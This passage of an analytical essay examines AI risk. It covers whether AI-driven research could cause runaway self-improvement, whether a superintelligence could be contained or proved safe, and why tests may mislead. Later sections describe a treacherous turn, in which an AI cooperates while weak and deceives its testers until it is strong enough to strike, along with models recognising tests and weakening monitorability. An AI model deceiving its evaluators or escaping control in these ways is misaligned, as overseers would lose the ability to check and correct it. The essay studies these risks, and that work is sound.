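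AI ability also has no natural unit. If the length of the tasks a system can finish doubles every few months, its progress is exponential when measured by task length but linear when measured by the number of doublings. Calculating the warning time requires a measure that tracks the danger and a rough idea of what level is dangerous. Both are fairly easy to find for infections, but people disagree about them for AI.

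Another objection is that exponential growth never lasts. In an old legend, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, doubling each time. In Levy and Tasoff's version, the king agrees and then finds that the total exceeds his kingdom's entire store. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) note that most or all real examples have a limit like this, and that a logistic model may describe them better in the long run. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling.

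Some people may guess low because they have seen growth level off, which would make their guesses more sensible than they look. That might excuse a cautious forecast about a real technology, but not the low guesses about bank deposits, where the question fixed the interest rate.

How reassuring the ceiling is depends on its height. Suppose the growth in the example above is logistic, with a ceiling ten times the dangerous level. The quantity still reaches the dangerous level in about 27 months, because its growth has barely slowed by then. With a ceiling at twice the dangerous level, it takes about 31 months. If the ceiling is below the dangerous level, the quantity never reaches it. The fact that all exponentials end is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think this one will end early enough.

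People can also extend a trend too far. At a growth rate of 26% a day, the outbreak in the Swiss experiment would within ten weeks infect more people than exist. In his dissertation, Meikle reports asking the computer scientist Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 ordinary people was 2055, which Meikle took as a sign that they underestimated the technology. At the end of 2026, people still drive nearly all of those miles, and the ordinary people's answer looks more plausible than it did then.

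An institution that follows the reaction rule will therefore raise some false alarms. Suppose that each further doubling has a 90% chance of happening, and that growth stops for good if one fails. At 1/64 of the threshold, the quantity has only a 53% chance of ever becoming dangerous. If the institution waits until the quantity is at a quarter of the threshold, that chance rises to 81%, but the institution then has eight months for a job that takes 24. Meikle thinks that warning people about a change that never comes does far less harm than failing to warn them about one that does. That is probably true of research and planning, but less clear for measures that would halt an industry.

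## Would AI ability keep multiplying once AI does the research?

A better AI should find the next improvement sooner, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Whether AI ability grows faster or levels off depends on which effect is stronger.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. Part of his evidence was that evolution kept selecting for larger brains in human ancestors, which suggests the returns on extra brainpower did not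 fall off steeply. This is thin evidence about software, since evolution did not use those brains to design better ones. Yudkowsky left the size of the returns open and asked people on each side to write down growth curves that historical evidence could refute.

### A model of the feedback

The research organisation Forethought later worked with curves of this kind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds the amount of computer hardware fixed and considers whether better software alone could keep speeding up progress. Let *A* be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling *A* is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. Let *R* now stand for all the research anyone has done so far. The model assumes that:

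*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the number of times the software doubles when total research doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means faster research:

d*R*/d*t* = *A*

To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing that research is twice as productive. The time for each doubling changes by a factor of:

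2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still.

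The table shows how much depends on *r* if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 121 days | 188 days |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 105 days | 144 days |

At *r* = 1, growth is exponential. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 275 days. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall at some point as software approached physical limits. Forethought thinks nobody knows how far those limits are above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

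An *r* of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, unless people arranged it. Forethought suggests they might, by adding barriers when progress felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened lockdowns during COVID-19.

Premise 4 could still hold if *r* is below 1, because it doesn't require runaway growth, only enough growth that people can no longer contain or stop the system. At *r* = 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including the gains from more and better hardware. But this growth would start from systems that could already do all of a researcher's work.

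### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers. According to Forethought, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling would take 19% longer than the last if *r* were 0.8, and a third less time if it were 2.4.

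Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle. Forethought gives these less weight because they are less relevant to leading AI systems. It adds that Epoch's preliminary work on language models suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

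Most of these central estimates are above 1, but the data behind them are poor. The number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort because it leaves out their skill and equipment. The figure for image recognition also concerns the computation needed to train a system, while the model concerns the computation needed to run one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models with ranges that fall on both sides of 1, and finds serious problems with the measures of both effort and results. As its title suggests, better experiments would help more than further analysis of the same figures. Runaway growth currently looks somewhat more likely than not within this model, but the model leaves out several things that could slow it down.

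### How fast has AI been improving?

Software progress is easiest to measure as efficiency, or how much less computing power it takes to reach the same performance. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on an efficiency doubling time of about six months, or a fourfold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which means doubling every four to five months.

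These figures leave out new abilities, which Forethought considers more important than doing old things more efficiently. They do suggest that much of AI's progress doesn't depend on building more chip factories. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the article, points out that the very strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

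Released models also lag behind the ones companies have internally. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, and that the one from November is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, and says that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, which means growth by this measure has been accelerating.

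Even forecasters who knew the trend underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of twelve hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She doesn't take that estimate literally, because the test had too few long tasks left that the model failed, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, this problem was part of METR's headline finding. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

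### How much of the research does AI already do?

More money and more people could explain a rising trend in ability, but the feedback model requires AI itself to be doing the research. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its AI model Claude then investigated how Anthropic carries out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over that work.

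By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully on its own. The measure is not ideal because Claude, the company's own product, rated its own importance, but a constant bias in the ratings would not by itself explain such a large rise in six months.

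Anthropic also counts code, and its staff merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. According to Infobae (October 2026), the company said in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how the eightfold increase might affect research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model treats research output as the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The answer changes little if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work. If AI helps less with the most important code,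 the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and if AI also writes wordier code than people, it could fall to about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5.

Research also needs computing power, so the whole company speeds up by less than its researchers do. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that overall speed is roughly labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With 2.8 times the labour and the same computing power, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Applying both steps to the 45-fold figure makes progress about 2.8 times as fast, but by then much of the code may be what Kwa calls barely useful, code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

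People's impressions can't replace this kind of estimate. Kwa mentions a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa says METR can no longer run this kind of trial because so many developers refuse to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on how AI speeds up developers.

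### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team looked at internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that more computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

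On METR's main measure, a scale that combines scores from many tests, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to do well on tests than its competitors' are.

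Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had not expected to find a substantial speed-up. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because the result surprised the people who obtained it, it deserves somewhat more trust than if it had confirmed their expectations.

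Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires overall progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

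A doubling of speed shows that the feedback exists, but we can learn little about *r* from it. A powerful new assistant would speed researchers up for a while even if *r* were 0.7. To distinguish a one-off boost from accelerating growth, METR would need to see whether the speed-up keeps rising as the AI improves, and one year of data is too short for that.

People are also still doing part of the work. If 10% of research needed people working at their present speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the other 90% instantly. The feedback model describes what happens once AI does that 10% too.

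Epoch's tests suggest that AI may not easily multiply its own ability by doing the research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious flaw in a system that has to judge its own improvements.

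These results don't contradict METR's, since an assistant can double a team's speed without being good enough to replace anyone on it. The weaknesses are in judgement, which may also be improving. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

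### Forecasts

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Every author now thinks that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

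*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

That "if" comes close to assuming that *r* is above 1. The forecasts are also less independent than they seem. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one company, and the others were responding to the same investigation. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, most of these dates would presumably move later together. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. But a forecaster can worry about a date without being sure of it, because something that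 doubles quickly gives little warning.

### Would computing power and slow experiments hold it back?

AI research depends on experiments, which need computers. A million automated researchers sharing today's machines might spend most of their time waiting for results. The feedback model leaves out this limit because it rests on the assumption that twice as much thinking produces twice as much research.

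In Greenblatt's formula, if computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the speed of research by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so growth accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. Epoch's central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition is no longer high enough, since each doubling would take 12% longer than the last. The estimates of *r* may also be too high, because researchers' computing power grew over the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress credited to people may have come from the added computing power.

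Forethought replies that better software lets experiments run on fewer chips. If an experiment that needs a thousand chips today needs only five hundred after the next doubling, the automated researchers can run twice as many on the same hardware. If this were true of every experiment, the shortage would ease as fast as the software improved, and the threshold would return to its original value of 1. The real threshold is probably somewhere between 1 and 1.8. Most of the estimates of *r* are also in that range, so they don't settle whether *r* is above the threshold.

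The reply assumes that small experiments show what will work in large systems. But some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help a little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If companies credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, they overstate what better software would achieve on a fixed set of computers. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing about how they measure it, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

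In practice, computing power will grow. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6 each year even with no gain in labour. In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only computing power limits the pace. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

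If computing power does matter this much, restricting it should slow progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving most of companies' computing power from research on new abilities to other uses, such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That delay would be useful, but they think it would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover unless governments used the time to agree on something more durable.

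Training time also limits progress, because a new generation of AI can take months to train however many researchers are available. Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. They can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better tools. Gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make systems more able, so progress would be slower than the basic equations imply, but it could still accelerate.

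### Do good ideas run out?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis have given too little evidence for a strong claim, that AI would keep improving itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded human intelligence. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that sustaining the steady doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

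Ideas do get harder to find, and the feedback model already accounts for this. Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, for a total of about 21 doublings. Over the same period, research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of chip density, so *r* was around 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but growth would still have run away if the chips had been doing the research. It is uncertain whether AI software resembles chips in this respect, and Epoch's figures suggest that its returns are lower.

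Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly while the power of their computers multiplied. But every 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. As with task lengths, how the growth looks depends on the unit, and neither side can settle the argument by picking the unit that suits it.

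Thorstad's argument works better against indefinite growth than against premise 4, because growth that eventually stops could still take AI beyond what people could handle. He could fairly reply that nobody has shown how much improvement that would require.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence cannot grow along one line because it consists of many different abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others. A calculator is already far better than people at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember the locations of thousands of nuts. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether an AI is "smarter than humans". Kelly also criticises "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone solves problems, because most discoveries also need experiments that take time.

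He seems to be right about the variety. In the Epoch tests, models could analyse a data centre as well as a contractor but were poor at recognising which of their own findings mattered. But the feedback can work without a single scale, because it requires only that AI get better at the particular mix of skills that AI research uses, which is all that *A* measures. His point about experiments is also weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI experiments run on computers and the research itself makes them cheaper.

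For anyone who expects rapid growth, a more serious version of his objection is that one weak skill could hold back all the others. Kwa's calculation gives some evidence against an extreme case of this. Suppose that extra coding were useless without a proportional increase in the rest of research, and that coding used to take half of researchers' time. Then even instant coding could at most have doubled Anthropic's code output, because researchers would have spent the time they saved on the rest of their work. Output actually rose eightfold. Unless most of that code was useless, faster coding has helped even where research judgement has lagged behind.

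## Could a superintelligence be confined or shown safe in advance?

Fast growth in AI ability would be less alarming if developers could contain each new system until they had checked it. Containment means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels that people control. A developer might contain a superintelligence permanently and use it as an adviser, or only until tests or a proof showed that it was safe to release.

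### A system that only answers questions

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) examines a problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers, which is how to make a system leakproof ("singularity" is another name for an intelligence explosion). In its purest form, a leakproof system runs in a simulated world inside a computer, and nothing it does there can get out. People watch from outside and decide later whether to give it access to the real world.

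But observing a system in a simulated world already lets it affect the real one, since what people see changes what they do next, and a simulation that nobody looked at would be pointless. People would also have to keep the system from learning about them, because understanding them well would make it better at influencing them. Developers now do the opposite and train their models on enormous amounts of human writing.

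Yampolskiy claimed only that the more secure environment he proposed "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence. A delay could be valuable with early systems that are not yet far more capable than people, because it would give developers time to study them.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a less extreme idea, the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this raises considerable difficulties. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle for a cancer treatment and gets back the structure of a molecule. Chemists make the molecule and doctors give it to patients. The oracle has then affected the world as much as if it had made the drug and treated the patients itself. If nobody makes the molecule, the oracle does no harm but is also useless to the hospital.

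Limiting how much information an oracle can give makes it less dangerous but also less useful. Picking one design out of a million takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. An oracle that gives engineers those 20 bits can lead them to the best design, which might save them years of work. If they can't judge the designs for themselves, it can just as easily lead them to the worst one.

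The trade-off is less severe when an answer is easier to check than to find. If an oracle factors a huge number, anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying the factors. A drug is harder to check, because a two-year trial won't reveal a harm that appears after ten years, and a plan for running an economy is harder still. People would probably most want a superintelligence's help with questions whose answers they couldn't check.

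In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) follow Bostrom in separating capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which tries to give it acceptable goals. Containment is a kind of capability control. In the extreme case they describe, developers isolate a system so completely that they give up its benefits. Containment matters most when developers have failed to give a system good goals, or can't tell whether they have succeeded.

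Competition makes the trade-off worse. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Yudkowsky argues that building a system too weak or restricted to be dangerous doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If each of the six had an independent 90% chance of containing its system, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 53%.

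### The halting problem

A developer that wants to release a system needs some way to establish that it is safe. The most demanding standard would be a mathematical guarantee, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general method can provide one. Their argument rests on the halting problem from computer science, which is to find a method that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

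Some cases are easy. A program that counts down from ten will stop, and a program that keeps adding one to a number will not. A very hard case is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and a whole number *n* above 2 such that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*. It stops only if it finds one. For more than 350 years nobody could show whether a counterexample existed, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s and so established that the search would never end. Running the program would not have settled the question, because however long it had run without finding a counterexample, it might still have found one later.

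Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called *Halt* could always make this prediction correctly in a finite time. A programmer could then write a second program, *Contrary*, that takes the code of any program and uses *Halt* to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. *Contrary* then runs forever if *Halt* predicts that the program would stop, and stops if *Halt* predicts that it would run forever.

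When *Contrary* is given its own code, it runs forever if *Halt* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *Halt* predicts that it will run forever. *Halt* is wrong in both cases, so *Halt* cannot exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing's result to show that a perfect harm-checker is impossible too. The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes. It returns TRUE if running the program on that input would harm people and FALSE if it would not.
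2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, with two instructions: run *T* on *I* in isolation, and after that do something that is certain to harm people.
3. Because *T* runs in isolation, it can't harm anyone itself. If *T* stops, *HaltHarm* goes on to its second instruction and harms people. If *T* runs forever, *HaltHarm* never gets that far and harms nobody.
4. Give *HaltHarm* to the harm-checker. The checker returns TRUE if *T* stops and FALSE if *T* runs forever.
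5. Anyone with the harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nobody can, so the harm-checker can't exist.

If *T* is the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, the checker has to return FALSE. To do so reliably, it would have to answer a question that took mathematicians centuries to answer, and every other question that someone could put in this form.

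To extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They count a system as containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, so they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

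### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the main reason. The centre takes the dangers of AI seriously, so it had no obvious motive to play them down. The response traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has some particular property. But engineers don't deal with arbitrary programs, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but individual statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

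Engineers have proved that an operating system does what its designers specified. People who do this work, called formal verification, often write their code so that it is easier to check. A developer could in principle design an AI to be checkable too.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to show how hard the problem is, but the example also illustrates CSER's point. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and the paper reported that researchers had still not managed to analyze about 40 machines with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, using methods that worked for those particular machines instead of a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues could fairly answer that larger machines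 need ever more complicated methods, without limit, and that a superintelligence would be far larger.

The theorem also rules out only a checker that makes no mistakes, whether by accepting a harmful program or by rejecting a harmless one. A checker that rejected everything would never let a harmful program through. The theorem also allows for a more useful checker, which would accept the programs it could prove harmless and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods exist and say, correctly, that the best people can hope for is a small but positive rate of error, but those errors could all be false alarms.

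The proof also doesn't depend on the system being intelligent, so it applies equally well to phone apps. The paper acknowledges that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps every day without worrying. It expresses doubt that anyone could be so relaxed about a superintelligence. That doubt seems right, but the reasons for it are a superintelligence's abilities and goals, which play no part in the theorem.

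The remaining dispute is over the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that developers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but people choose what to work out for reasons, so their behaviour isn't unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that problems like epidemics and climate change are too broad for such restrictions.

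That last step is a prediction about engineering. No theorem supports it, though at present it looks like a good prediction. Developers train large neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and training doesn't arrange the parameters in a way that anyone can check. CSER itself warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences and may be unpredictable in practice. The case for pessimism is therefore much stronger for the systems developers are building now than for every system they could build.

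The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, blurred this difference by saying that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". But the paper proves nothing about whether developers could give a particular system good goals or find a containment method that works for that system alone.

The people most worried about superintelligence aren't asking for a perfect guarantee of safety. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI that could do a vital piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers aren't on course to achieve even that. His doubts are about what they can learn from training and testing.

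### Why good test results may mislead

In practice, developers rely on testing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that testing a system at or above human level may itself be dangerous, because some goals would give the system reason to interfere with the test environment or influence the people running it.

Tests that go perfectly could also mislead people. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which a driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. As engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, so people conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox. The more intelligent they make it, the better it behaves, and eventually they let it out.

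Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to arrange the world to suit its own goals. As in the paperclip factory example, a system that would probably lose a fight has reason to comply whatever it wants, so a system with bad goals would behave the same way during the tests as one with good goals.

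A test provides evidence only to the extent that good and bad systems respond to it differently. Suppose developers think a new system is equally likely to have good goals or to be an indifferent optimiser, and that a system with good goals always passes their test. If an indifferent optimiser would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that they have built one from 50% to 9%. If it would pass 95% of the time, because it can work out what the testers hope to see, a pass lowers the probability only to 49%. Even passing ten independent tests of that kind would lower it only to 37%.

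Bostrom warns against picturing the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might accept being switched off if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals, so its cooperation would not prove that its goals were good.

The turn could also happen without any deceit at first. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it does this best by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests would accurately show the AI pleasing its sponsor in the intended way, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because the AI would not yet have thought of the plan.

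The deceitful version requires more, because the system must have goals that extend beyond the test, understand that people are testing it, and hide those goals well from the start. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, thinks that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. This is persuasive if ability grows gradually, because a system would presumably deceive people clumsily before it could do so well. But it would be hard to know whether the response worked. Retraining might make the system honest or make it better at deceiving, and it could pass the next test in either case.

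Some current models can already tell when they are being tested, as newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated hacking incident. That wasn't a treacherous turn, since if anything the models behaved worse in the simulation than they might have elsewhere. But a model's ability to recognize a test makes its results a poorer guide to what it will do in real use. Monitoring systems after release is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

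### Is there only one attempt?

Engineers normally learn what works from failed attempts. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people would have only one chance at what he calls the "first critical try", the first time they run a system able to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. People can learn from weaker systems' mistakes beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure on that try to learn from it. He thinks nearly all of the danger comes from having no second chance. He expects that people would find out which methods work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

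He gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems might not carry over. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem may be absent at first, or may come back after developers thought they had fixed it. Deliberate deception of developers also appears only at some level of ability. Without evidence about when it appears, someone might reasonably guess that it falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear, so that about half of them would first appear after systems had begun to deceive people. Experiments can provide some evidence about the timing.

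Researchers can try to trigger the later problems early, in safe conditions, and study them. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps as long as they foresee all the important problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system, but he thinks that is a lot to ask.

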